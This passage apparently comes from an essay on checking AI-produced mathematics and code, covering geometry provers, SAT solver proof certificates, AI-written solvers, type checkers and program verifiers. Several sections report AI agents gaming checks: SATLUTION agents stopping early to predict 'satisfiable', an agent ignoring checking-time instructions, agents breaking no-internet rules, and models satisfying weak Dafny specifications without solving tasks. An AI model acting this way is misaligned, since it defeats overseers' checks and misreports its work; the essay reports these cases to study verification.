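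These figures were good evidence for learning. The engine solved half the problems unaided, four more with hand-written suggestions, and eleven more with learned suggestions instead. But the advantage of learning depended on how good the hand-written alternative was, and other researchers soon found better alternatives.

### A faster engine and a better model

AlphaGeometry2 improved the symbolic engine in several ways. The old engine searched for similar triangles by trying combinations of points, while the new one computes a code for each triangle's shape and checks for repeated codes. Its core was also rewritten in C++, a faster programming language, and it now takes 3.4 seconds on average for a set of hard problems that used to take 1,180 seconds. The new engine can also handle two names for the same point, which makes a common proof technique possible. To prove that the intersection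 of two lines is on a circle, one defines a second point where one of the lines meets the circle, then proves that the two points coincide.

The test set grew to 50 problems, covering all the olympiad's geometry from 2000 to 2024. AlphaGeometry solved 27 of them and AlphaGeometry2 solved 42. Without a language model, the old engine solved 14 and the new one 16, so the faster engine added little by itself. Its speed matters mostly in combination with the model, because each of the model's suggestions requires another run of the engine.

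Chervonyi and colleagues report no run that pairs the old model with the new engine, or the new model with the old engine, so nobody can divide the gain exactly between the two. Their other results suggest that the larger model was not the main cause. After only 250 training steps, a new model solved 27 problems with the new engine, as many as the entire first system. A model with 3.3 billion parameters did no better than smaller ones, and prior training on general mathematics didn't raise its score either. Running several models together and sharing the facts they found did help, because different models produced different points.

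A third cause of the improvement was a more expressive language for stating problems. The old language could express 66% of the olympiad's geometry problems, and the new one can express 88% because it allows moving points and more kinds of equations. Ten of the 15 additional problems that AlphaGeometry2 solved were outside the original 30, and the old language couldn't express most of the problems outside that set. People designed the new language, so part of the improvement came from more hand-built structure.

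### The same problems without a neural network

Wu's method, published by the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün in 1978, proves geometry theorems by algebra. Put the isosceles triangle on a grid with B at (0, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). The assumption AB = AC becomes x² + y² = (1 − x)² + y², which simplifies to

2x − 1 = 0

The angles at B and C are equal if their slopes are, so if y/x = y/(1 − x). Clearing the fractions gives

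y(1 − 2x) = 0

The left side equals −y(2x − 1), and 2x − 1 is zero by assumption, so the theorem follows without anyone having to think of the midpoint. Wu's method carries out this kind of elimination systematically for much larger sets of equations. It also lists the degenerate cases, such as a triangle flattened into a line, that the theorem must exclude. However, the equations can grow too large for a computer's memory, and the proofs don't show a human reader why the theorem is true.

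Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran it on a laptop and solved 15, 14 of them in under five seconds each, even though their software couldn't express four of the problems. Combined with AlphaGeometry's engine, but without a neural network, the method solved 21. Wu's method solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had missed, so together they solved 27.

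Duan and colleagues went further with HAGeo, which also adds points to a diagram and runs a deduction engine, but uses fixed rules to choose the points. It computes coordinates for the diagram and looks for coincidences. In any triangle, for example, the midpoint between a corner and the point where the three altitudes meet lies on the circle through the midpoints of the sides, so HAGeo would consider adding it. Each attempt adds at most six points, picked at random from such candidates, and the system makes up to 4,096 attempts per problem.

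| Method | Neural network | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| Wu's method alone | No | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with older hand-written rules | No | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with Wu's method | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25, one with an invalid proof |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | No | 25 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

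HAGeo's engine runs about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's original one, and at that speed, randomly chosen points did as well as those from a network trained on 100 million theorems. Liu (2026) argues in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that systems like AlphaGeometry still resemble brute force because the model only prunes a search through a narrow, fixed space. The success of random points supports this description.

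The 30 problems are fairly easy by olympiad standards, so Duan and colleagues also assembled 409 problems with difficulty ratings. AlphaGeometry solved 43% of them, random points 50% and HAGeo 64%, with roughly the same number of engine runs for each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGeometry, which had to use its own slower engine and a narrower search than in the original paper, so the results don't isolate the value of the network's suggestions. AlphaGeometry solved none of the 22 hardest problems, and HAGeo solved only two, even with four times as many attempts.

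Learning could still help with the hardest problems. TongGeometry, another system that combines a network with an engine, also solved all 30 problems. According to *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), a learned estimate of which partial solutions were promising was instrumental in solving the two hardest. But HAGeo solved one of those two, problem 6 from 2008, by adding only two points, both feet of perpendiculars. For most of this benchmark, the network was useful but not necessary, while the successful specialized systems all had a fast engine.

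### The same problems without an engine

General language models failed at these problems for a long time. GPT-4 solved none of the original 30 when it had to write the whole proof. In February 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none of the 50.

Five months later, a newer Gemini model and an experimental OpenAI model each earned full marks on five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Both missed only the problem about covering a grid with tiles, so both solved the geometry problem.

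*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra competed in that year's olympiad without a formal prover, external tools or internet access. Three versions of the model wrote 384 attempts at each problem, following prompts that suggested different strategies. Two of the versions judged the attempts, and if none passed, all three revised the best ones using the criticism. The official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for gold. It got full marks on the geometry problem, although nothing in the procedure is specific to geometry.

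Two Chinese systems did better still. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports perfect scores for Huawei's Celia and for dots-note-3.0, from the social media company Xiaohongshu. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) distinguishes these officially graded results from four more perfect scores that an investor announced and AI agents graded. Neither company has published enough about its methods to show whether its system used a geometry tool, so Nemotron is the better evidence that a model can manage without one.

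The engine still needs far less computation than general models on the problems it can handle. AlphaGeometry2 solved the 2024 geometry problem within 30 seconds, and HAGeo needed less than 20 seconds on ordinary processors for each of the 2024 and 2025 problems. Nemotron used 1,464 hours of GPU time to find its six proofs. General models replaced the engine for finding solutions because they can also do algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and because nobody has to translate the problem for them first.

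Systems like Nemotron do not offer the symbolic engine's guarantee of correctness. Nemotron's judges are learned verifiers, and they overrated its work on the two problems where it scored only one point. Specialists still build systems with symbolic engines. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) pairs a small trained model with a symbolic solver, and found that prompting general models to suggest points brought only modest gains.

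### Geometry inside Lean

Lean could in principle have supplied the guarantee from the start. But *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that in 2024 Lean's mathematical library lacked so much basic geometry, including circles inscribed in triangles, that many olympiad problems were impractical even to state. DeepMind therefore left the geometry to AlphaGeometry2. Two Lean provers from 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle, also came with separate geometry engines.

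By August 2026, a Lean prover could do without a symbolic deduction engine. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a general language model plans the proof, splits it into lemmas, and turns some of them into equations between coordinates. If Lean's own tactics can't prove an equation, the model calls a computer algebra program, which looks for multipliers that express the conclusion in terms of the assumptions, like the −y in the isosceles example. Finding the multipliers can take a long calculation, but they serve as a certificate that Lean can check just by multiplying out and comparing.

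This arrangement separates search from checking, which AlphaGeometry's engine had combined. The language model and the algebra program search for a proof, and Lean's kernel checks it. Shen and colleagues used it to obtain Lean proofs for 44 olympiad problems, including the one from 2026.

Hand-written tools still do a lot of the searching. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the language model, MechGeo proved 73 of 231 test statements. Without the algebra program it proved 29, and without the library that converts geometry to equations it proved 19. Replacing the model with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol raised the full system's total to 175. The researchers didn't test that version with either tool removed, so it is unclear how much it depends on them. If MechGeo follows the pattern of the other Lean provers, it will come to depend on the tools less, but algebra programs take so little compute that there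 may be little reason to drop them.

Moving to Lean also exposed the cases that AlphaGeometry's engine had settled by checking a diagram. Sinha and colleagues quote a joke among specialists that "geometry problems never take care of degeneracies", but a theorem in Lean covers every degenerate case that its statement doesn't exclude. Of 43 older olympiad problems that a language model had translated, 14 were false as stated. One, from 2007, did not rule out a "parallelogram" with all four corners on one line and two of them at the same point. MechGeo found that counterexample and verified it in Lean. People then added the missing condition, and MechGeo proved the corrected theorem. It also proved corrected versions of the other 13.

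Human review had been a weak safeguard against faulty translations. Three experts judged 157 of 200 machine-translated geometry problems faithful to the originals by majority vote. MechGeo then disproved 22 of those 157.

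## SAT solvers and their certificates

A SAT (satisfiability) solver determines whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuit designs, and mathematicians use them on problems with too many cases to examine by hand. Szeider notes that they routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. AI agents now write entire SAT solvers, and people can use these solvers without reading their code because a separate program can check every answer.

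A solver usually receives the formula as a list of *clauses*. A clause such as "a or not b" is true if a is true or b is false, and the formula is true only if all its clauses are. For example, the clauses "a or b" and "not a or b" are satisfiable together because both are true whenever b is.

### Why a "no" is harder to check

If a SAT solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, it can print the values it found, and a checker can quickly substitute them into every clause, even when the formula is huge. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that every combination of values fails. A checker cannot try them all, because 300 variables already have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the solver has to supply a proof that none of them works.

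Without a proof, little about an "unsatisfiable" answer can be checked. Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), the results page of a contest for a related type of solver, explains that the organizers verify every "satisfiable" answer. For an "unsatisfiable" answer, they only check that no other solver found a solution, and they warn that such an answer "is not reliable".

Better engineering probably can't remove the difference. A list of values is never longer than the list of variables, but most complexity theorists believe that in any proof system some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof. Nobody has proved this, and doing so would also settle the P versus NP problem.

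### A proof in two lines

No values of a and b satisfy all four of these clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

The proof uses *unit propagation*, the rule that if every option in a clause except one is false, the remaining option must be true. The proof's first line is the new clause "a". To check it, the checker sets a to false. Clause 1 then requires b to be true, and clause 2 requires b to be false. This is a contradiction, so a must be true, and the checker adds "a" to the list as clause 5.

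The second line is the *empty clause*, which has no options and so can never be true. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 then requires b to be true, and clause 4 requires b to be false. This time the checker reaches a contradiction without supposing anything, so the original clauses can't all be true.

This kind of check is called *reverse unit propagation*, or RUP. It suits most solvers, which guess values and, when a guess leads to a contradiction, record a new clause that rules out the combination of values responsible. The proof is largely a log of these learned clauses.

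The standard format, DRAT, adds two features to RUP. A proof can delete clauses it no longer needs, which keeps the checker fast. It can also add a clause that doesn't follow from the formula, as long as the addition can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, a proof can introduce a new variable x as an abbreviation for "a and b" by adding the clauses "x or not a or not b", "not x or a" and "not x or b". The original clauses never mention x, so they can't imply the new ones. But any solution to the original clauses can be extended to satisfy the new ones by giving x the value of "a and b", so if the longer list is contradictory, the original was too.

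A third format, LRAT, also lists the clauses to use at each step. With a as variable 1, the whole proof is:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only variable 1, and directs the checker to clauses 1 and 2. The second adds clause 6, which is empty, and directs it to clauses 5, 3 and 4. A zero ends each list. These hints spare the checker from searching for the next clause to propagate, which would otherwise be most of its work in a formula with millions of clauses.

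### Checkers small enough to prove correct

A competitive solver has to choose which variable to guess next, which learned clauses to keep, when to start over and how to simplify the formula. The code for this runs to tens of thousands of lines, and experts have spent decades tuning it. An LRAT checker only has to look up the clauses listed in the certificate and confirm that they lead to a contradiction.

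Such a program is small enough to prove correct. One example is cake_lpr, by Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen. SAT Competition's *Output Format*, the 2026 rules for the field's main contest, lists it among the verified checkers. Its soundness proof shows that no line it accepts can make a satisfiable list of clauses unsatisfiable. A list containing the empty clause is unsatisfiable, so if the list ends up containing it, the original formula must have been unsatisfiable too. A verified compiler extends this guarantee to the machine code, as it does for the proof assistant Candle.

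Solvers usually write a shorter proof without hints, and an unverified program called an *elaborator* adds the hints to produce an LRAT proof. As with a Lean tactic, a bug in the elaborator can make the checker reject a valid proof but can't make it accept an invalid one.

As with formal statements in Lean, someone still has to make sure that the clauses describe the intended problem.

### What certificates cost

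A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with a² + b² = c². In 2016, Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be colored red or blue without giving all three members of any triple the same color, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. A coloring certifies the first result and is easy to check, but the proof of the second took up about 200 terabytes.

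Heule's proof for a similar problem, Schur number five, was ten times as large, at about two petabytes. Five colors are enough to color the numbers from 1 to 160 so that no a, b and a + b all have the same color, but they are not enough for 1 to 161. A formally verified checker accepted the proof of impossibility.

A proof can be long because the proof system is weak rather than because the problem is hard. For example, a formula stating that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes, with no more than one in each, needs 420 variables and 4,221 clauses, and anyone can see by counting that it is false. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that in *resolution*, the form of reasoning behind ordinary clause learning, the shortest proofs that such formulas are false grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. A proof that uses abbreviations can be far shorter, but a solver has to find the right ones.

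Another remedy is a richer proof language. VeriPB, which the competition also accepts, lets a proof add inequalities together. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, each pigeon is in at least one hole, so the total is at least 21, but each hole holds at most one pigeon, so the total is at most 20. The contradiction takes a few lines once the proof has combined the pairwise clauses into a limit for each hole. The checker's designers therefore influence which solvers are practical, because a solver must express even a clever argument in a language the checker can read.

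Everyday certificates also take a lot of storage and computation. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) reports that solvers in its contest for pseudo-Boolean problems, which use such inequalities directly, generated more than five terabytes of proofs. In the main SAT contest, ordinary solvers must certify both "yes" and "no" answers, but solvers that run on many processors at once need only give the values behind a "yes" (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*). SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe, reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that a version of its parallel solver that checked proofs while running performed significantly worse than the fast version. The group has also designed a proof format that many processors can write and check together.

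### Networks that guess

NeuroSAT, a neural network that Daniel Selsam and colleagues introduced in 2018, learned to predict whether a formula was satisfiable. It received only one bit of feedback per training problem, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". The researchers could often read a satisfying assignment from the network's internal state, though they had not trained it to produce one. This worked for 70% of the satisfiable random problems with 40 variables.

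A "no" from NeuroSAT was only a prediction that the problem was unsatisfiable. It answered "no" for 96% of the unsatisfiable test problems, but also for 27% of the satisfiable ones. The test set had equal numbers of both, so about 22% of the "no" answers were wrong, and NeuroSAT gave users no way to tell which.

Later researchers mostly put networks inside conventional solvers, which still did the logic and wrote the proofs. *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* (2026) used a network to suggest which variables the established solver CaDiCaL should consider first. As in AlphaGeometry, a bad suggestion only wastes time. With the network's suggestions, CaDiCaL solved 238 formulas instead of 236 on the 2023 competition set, 256 instead of 252 on the 2024 set, and 246 instead of 240 on the 2025 set.

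A language model can also help by proposing an extra constraint that may be false. Szeider describes this for a scheduling puzzle about groups of golfers. The model proposed fixing every golfer's group in the second week, and problems that had gone unsolved for ten hours then took three minutes. Any schedule found this way also solves the original problem. But if no schedule satisfies the extra constraint, one may still exist without it, so a solver has to work on the original problem in parallel.

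### SATLUTION

In 2025, language models moved from advising solvers to rewriting them. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, an NVIDIA system in which one Claude model planned changes to a solver and another edited the code. The system started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. After each round of changes, it tested the new version on all 400 of that year's formulas, which took about an hour on 800 computers, and gave the models detailed results.

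A version had to pass two tests before it could earn any reward for speed. First, it had to compile and run on 115 easy formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer. Then it ran on a larger set of formulas with known answers. For every "yes", a checker substituted the values into the formula, and for every "no", an external program checked the DRAT proof.

After 70 rounds, the best three versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400 formulas from the 2025 SAT Competition, which the agents had never seen. The winner and runner-up of that contest solved 334 and 331 on the same computers. The researchers ran these tests themselves, but both rivals did slightly better in them than in the contest. The developers of the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, had also used language models, so Yu and colleagues aren't quite right to call the rivals human-designed.

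The tests caught eleven versions that crashed on some formulas, four that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and nine that became much slower. In an earlier trial of 20 rounds without the researchers' written rules, seven versions failed and eight were much slower. Some of the agents' ideas in that trial amounted to gaming the checker, such as stopping early and predicting that a formula was satisfiable. A system that rewarded speed without checking certificates could easily have selected for such ideas.

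Yu and colleagues report that no version that passed both tests gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas. This is good evidence about the solvers, but it comes from a sample. A user who checks the certificate for each new answer doesn't have to assume the sample was representative.

A follow-up, *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (2026), applied the method to ABC, a circuit-design program with more than 1.2 million lines of code. For this task, it replaced the test with a formal check that two circuits are equivalent.

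### A new solver for $37

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) went further and had agents write solvers from scratch, each for a single family of formulas. They used 189 families from more than 20 years of competitions. For each family, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol 80% of the formulas and held back the rest for testing. A solver took an average of an hour and a half to produce and cost $37.

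Many of these specialists worked out what problem the clauses originally described and solved that instead. One recognized formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved them unsatisfiable by counting rows. Almost all checked for unfamiliar formulas and answered "unknown" on them. This makes a specialist very incomplete as a general solver, but its user can run another solver on those formulas.

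The selected specialists contain nearly 500,000 lines of code. The researchers used language models to classify the methods in them because nobody was going to read all the code. Users don't need to read it to trust the answers, since an answer with a valid certificate is correct whether the solver's author was an expert, a language model or someone trying to cheat. Of the cases so far, this is the clearest example of a generator that people can use without understanding or trusting it.

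Green and colleagues ran each specialist solver on every family except its own. The checking programs rejected answers in only seven of these pairings. Six of the rejections were mistakes, caused by an elaborator bug that mishandled clauses with repeated entries. The other came from a solver that read its input in blocks of 64 kilobytes. If a minus sign fell at the end of a block, the solver lost it and turned "not x" into "x". Ordinary testing would probably have missed this error, but the checker caught it by comparing the answer with the original formula.

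Checking removed much of the specialists' speed advantage. The table compares specialists with the best conventional solver for each family, or with the tool that a real system normally uses. Numbers above 1 mean the specialist was faster. Family scores also include a penalty for unsolved formulas.

| Task | Without checking time | With checking time |
|---|---|---|
| All 189 families, average | 12 | 5 |
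| binary-tree-parity | About 323,000 | About 323,000 |
| purdom-instances | 917 | 0.28 |
| New circuits from the OpenTitan project | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| New C programs, checked with CBMC | 0.38 | 0.11 |

On the purdom-instances family, the agent found a proof that was quick to write but very slow to check. It was instructed to keep checking time low, but its score left that time out, so it had little incentive to comply. Including checking time in the score would be an obvious fix.

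The last two rows cover only problems that both tools could handle. The OpenTitan specialist declined eight of the 16 new circuit comparisons, while the usual tool finished all of them. The usual tools in these real systems don't check certificates by default, so their users are trusting the solver. That may be reasonable when experts have tested the solver for years, but it would be reckless when an agent has just written it.

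### What a certificate doesn't show

Like a Lean proof, a certificate shows that an answer is correct, but not how the system got it. Green and colleagues banned their agents from using the internet or copying in an existing solver. They used language models to check all 567 runs for violations, reviewed the flagged runs by hand, and repeated the seven in which agents had broken the rules.

In 2026 the SAT Competition's organizers created separate prizes for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers and excluded these solvers from the regular prizes. The technical requirements are the same for all solvers, and the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* disqualifies any solver that gives a wrong answer or a wrong certificate. The separation therefore seems to be about credit rather than trust. It also relies on entrants to be honest about their use of AI. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti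 and colleagues (2026), in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*, state that their code was not AI-tuned and has no lines written by autonomous AI, but no proof checker could confirm that.

AI-written solvers already perform well enough that the question of credit matters. A solver that Green and colleagues built from over a hundred specialists won what they call the competition's "SAT track", presumably the ranking for satisfiable formulas. The overall winner among ordinary solvers, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276 formulas.

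### When the proof is harder to write than the solver

Agents have also built solvers for richer problems, where certificates are less mature. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an agent that wrote an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to things like numbers and functions. On the one theory it covered, the solver handled nearly as many problems as leading solvers. Producing proofs that Lean would accept was the hardest part. It took a lot of human guidance and still failed on some problems, because the agent had trouble recording everything the solver had done.

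Another AI-written SMT solver, described in *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026), solved more linear arithmetic problems than the winner of that category in the 2026 competition. Its developers acknowledge that combining so many algorithms raises doubts about correctness. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026), which covers solvers that satisfy as many clauses as possible, also calls trust a central challenge. It warns that an agent may write code that works on the available benchmarks without implementing the intended algorithm.

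If every answer came with a certificate, that worry would mostly be about speed. As agents make solvers easier to write, more of the remaining human work is designing proof formats that cover more kinds of reasoning and are quick to check. Green and colleagues ask what a format designed for specialist solvers would look like, since checking has become the bottleneck for some of their solvers.

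## Type checkers, program verifiers and tests for AI-written code

Most programs can't supply a certificate with each answer, as a SAT solver can. Nobody has a proof format for the output of a web server or a payroll system, so developers check the program itself instead. What they learn when it passes depends on the kind of check:

| Check | What an acceptance guarantees | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
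| Tests | The program gave the expected results | Only those tried |
| Scoring program | The results earned a certain score, if the scoring is accurate | Only those tried |
| Type checker | No operation receives the wrong kind of value | All |
| Program verifier | The program meets its specification | All that the specification allows |

Of the three, program verifiers give the strongest guarantee. Tests and type checkers are harder to rank, because a test can examine any behavior but only on a few inputs, while a type checker covers every input but checks very little about each. For example, a type checker accepts a program that adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, because 5 is a number.

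### What a type checker rejects

A type checker gives every expression a type, such as number or text, and confirms that each operation suits the types of its inputs. Lean's kernel also works by checking types, but Lean's types can state theorems, while those of ordinary languages express much simpler facts. Here is a function in TypeScript, a popular language for web programming:

```typescript
function f(n: number): number {
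  if (n * n < 0) return "negative";
  return n;
}
```

The first line declares that the function returns a number. The second would return text if a square were negative, which never happens, so the declaration is correct. The type checker rejects the function anyway, because it doesn't work out whether the condition can be true. That would be easy here, but a programmer could also write a condition that is true only if a search finds a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture. No program can settle every such question, so a type checker that always finishes and is sound, meaning it never lets a type error through, must be incomplete, meaning it rejects some harmless programs too.

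Programmers sometimes need to get around this, so most languages have an escape hatch. In TypeScript it is the type `any`, which turns off checking for a value. If `x` has type `any` and contains the text "5", a program can assign it to a variable `n` declared as a number. Then `n + 1` gives "51", and the type checker reports no error. Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, has blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers can use operations that the compiler can't check, such as reading from an arbitrary memory address. The programmer is then responsible for the result.

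These escape hatches resemble Lean's `sorry`, but Lean reports which theorems depend on a `sorry`, while TypeScript accepts an explicit `any` without a warning. A model rewarded only for code that compiles could learn to use `any` everywhere. A fixed rule against `any` would be easy to add, like the rules against extra axioms in Lean.

### Steering a model with types

Developers usually run a type checker on finished code. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) uses one while a language model is still writing. The model produces code one token (a short piece of text) at a time. After each token, the system checks whether the unfinished program can still become a well-typed one. If it can't, the system sets that token's probability to zero and draws another.

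An ordinary type checker can't do this, because it treats any half-written program as an error. The researchers had to build a checker that tracks the types of all the variables so far and searches for ways to complete the current expression. In one example, the code had declared `num` as a number and continued with `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` takes text. Without this checker, the model CodeLlama wrote a comma next, which made the number the first argument and caused a type error. The checker searched for operations that turn a number into text and found `.toString()`, so it ruled out the comma but allowed a dot. CodeLlama then wrote `.toString()` and finished the program correctly.

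The researchers tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors, and 6% were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. Type constraints cut the number of programs that failed to compile by 74.8% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and by 56.0% on MBPP, a similar set. Removing every syntax error would have cut that number by only 9.0% and 4.8%, respectively.

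The effect on correctness was much smaller, since a program with correct types can still compute the wrong thing. The number of newly written programs that passed their unit tests rose by about 3.5%. The benefit was larger, at 37%, when the task was to repair a program that didn't compile.

Steering can also make a model fail by pushing it into code it would not otherwise have written. In one case, the system stopped CodeLlama from calling a `.sort` function that didn't exist for that value. CodeLlama chose `.toString` instead, then added one conversion after another, each with valid types, and never finished the program.

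The steering system has more than 11,000 lines of hand-built code and covers only part of TypeScript, and another language would need its own version. Better models also need less steering. Of 636 attempts at HumanEval tasks, the smallest Gemma 2 model produced 103 programs that failed to compile, and the largest produced 15. Research on the method continues, as in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), but a coding agent can also run the compiler and read its error messages, as the recent Lean provers do. If coding follows the same path as theorem proving, steering will matter less, but coding agents will still use type checkers.

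### A loop and its invariant

A program verifier needs a specification as well as a program. It turns the two into logical formulas that are all true only if the program meets the specification. Loops cause most of the difficulty, because they can run any number of times. This one adds up the first n odd numbers:

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    s = s + 2*i + 1
    i = i + 1
```

The specification is that for any whole number n ≥ 0, the loop ends with s = n². For n = 3, the loop computes 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. To prove this for every n, the verifier needs a *loop invariant*, a statement about the variables that stays true however many times the loop has run. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for a useful invariant. It must be true before the loop starts, each pass must preserve it, and it must imply the specification when the loop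 ends.

Finding an invariant takes some insight, but checking one is routine, so a language model can guess and an SMT solver can check. For each condition, the solver looks for values of the variables that violate it. Suppose the model makes three guesses:

| Guess | True at the start | Preserved | Implies s = n² at the end | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = i | Yes | No | No | n = 2, i = 1, s = 1: one pass gives i = 2, s = 4 |
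| s = i² | Yes | Yes | No | n = 0, i = 1, s = 1 |
| s = i² and i ≤ n | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The second guess is true, since i² + 2i + 1 = (i + 1)², but it is too weak. The loop ends once i is at least n, and the guess doesn't rule out i > n. The solver's counterexample could never occur in a real run, because with n = 0 the loop doesn't run, but it shows that the guess lacks an upper bound on i. Once the model adds i ≤ n, it follows that i = n when the loop ends, so s = n².

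A counterexample is easy to confirm by substituting its values. When the solver finds none, the user has to trust the solver or get a proof from it, as with an "unsatisfiable" answer from a SAT solver.

Pirzada and colleagues built this process into a verifier for C programs. It first tries to prove the program without help, then tests simple invariants that it generates by fixed rules, and calls a language model only if both fail. With its best model, which ran on a single local machine, it solved 431 of 499 problems. The steps without a language model solved 75 of them. Those steps also helped a weak model, a small Llama, which solved 342 problems with them and 307 without.

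They had excluded another 21 problems because the numbers inevitably grew too large for their variables. The loop above can also overflow in C. If s is an ordinary 32-bit integer, n² no longer fits once n exceeds 46,340. The proof in the table is about whole numbers of any size, so a verifier that ignored this limit would prove something false about the C program.

### Invariants for machines

The same method can establish that a moving machine stays out of danger. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, applied it to systems described by equations of motion, such as robots and vehicles. In their main example, a point moves in the plane. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disk of radius 1 around (2, 2). A language model proposed a rule for controlling the point, along with the certificate

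W = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it. Four conditions have to be true. The control rule must stay within the machine's limits, W must be at least 0 wherever the point can start, W must be negative throughout the forbidden disk, and W must be increasing whenever it equals 0. The last condition means that a point on the circle always moves back inside. The point can therefore never cross the circle, so it never reaches the forbidden disk.

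SMT solvers proved the first three conditions within their time limit. The fourth involved a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. A language model then tried to prove it in Lean. Its first two attempts failed, one because it used the wrong name for a lemma, but Lean accepted the third. Cao and colleagues required a proof of the original conditions, whereas earlier methods often avoided such difficulties by changing the problem slightly, for example by replacing the cosine with a polynomial.

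The system found and verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, or 77%, compared with 60% when the model got only one attempt without feedback. SMT solvers alone could not finish checking 22 of those 81 certificates. The guarantees apply to the equations, so if the equations model a real robot's friction incorrectly, the robot could still enter the forbidden area.

### When a verified program does the wrong thing

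A harder task is to write both a program and the proof that it meets a given specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, calls this vericoding, after a benchmark of that name. The benchmark's 2025 scores are now mostly out of date. In May 2026, Tan reported that a model working in Lean solved 46.2% of a pilot set of the benchmark's problems by repairing its own errors, and 69.2% when it also split each problem into smaller goals. On VERINA, a larger benchmark, the second method solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved problems.

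These figures probably understate what the best current models can do, since such models quickly went on to solve all of PutnamBench. But realistic software is still harder than benchmark problems. Tan also built a test from a cryptography library used in the messaging app Signal, and the first results were weak.

Tan's experiments show that training against a good verifier can still go wrong when specifications are weak. Tan rewarded open models for writing programs that passed verification in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications next to the code and an SMT solver checks the code against them. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of the apparent progress came from tasks whose specifications the models had learned to satisfy without solving the intended problem.

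People can easily write such a specification by accident. For example, someone might specify a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a verifier will correctly accept it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

Tan removed tasks whose specifications were too weak or easy to exploit, which makes the results more believable, and let the models revise their programs after seeing the verifier's output. The pass rate then rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

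De Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers every input, while a test suite covers only some. That is true of the proof, but Tan's models gamed the specification.

### lean-zip

The best-known attempt to have AI write verified software is lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, which many programs use. De Moura describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude build it with little guidance and no special tools. Claude first wrote a readable version of the compression method in Lean. It then ran zlib's existing tests on that version and, once they passed, stated and proved theorems about the program. When de Moura wrote in February 2026, Claude was still writing a faster version and proving that it behaved the same way as the first.

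The main theorem is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

So compressing data and then decompressing it cannot lose any of it. The size limit has no practical purpose. Claude needed some limit to finish the proof and picked one that worked. De Moura expects a human engineer would have removed it.

This guarantee is valuable, but by itself it doesn't require any compression, because a program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy the same equation. The evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib comes partly from tests. De Moura says they confirmed that the two are equivalent, but tests can only support that conclusion and can't prove it, because they cover a limited number of files.

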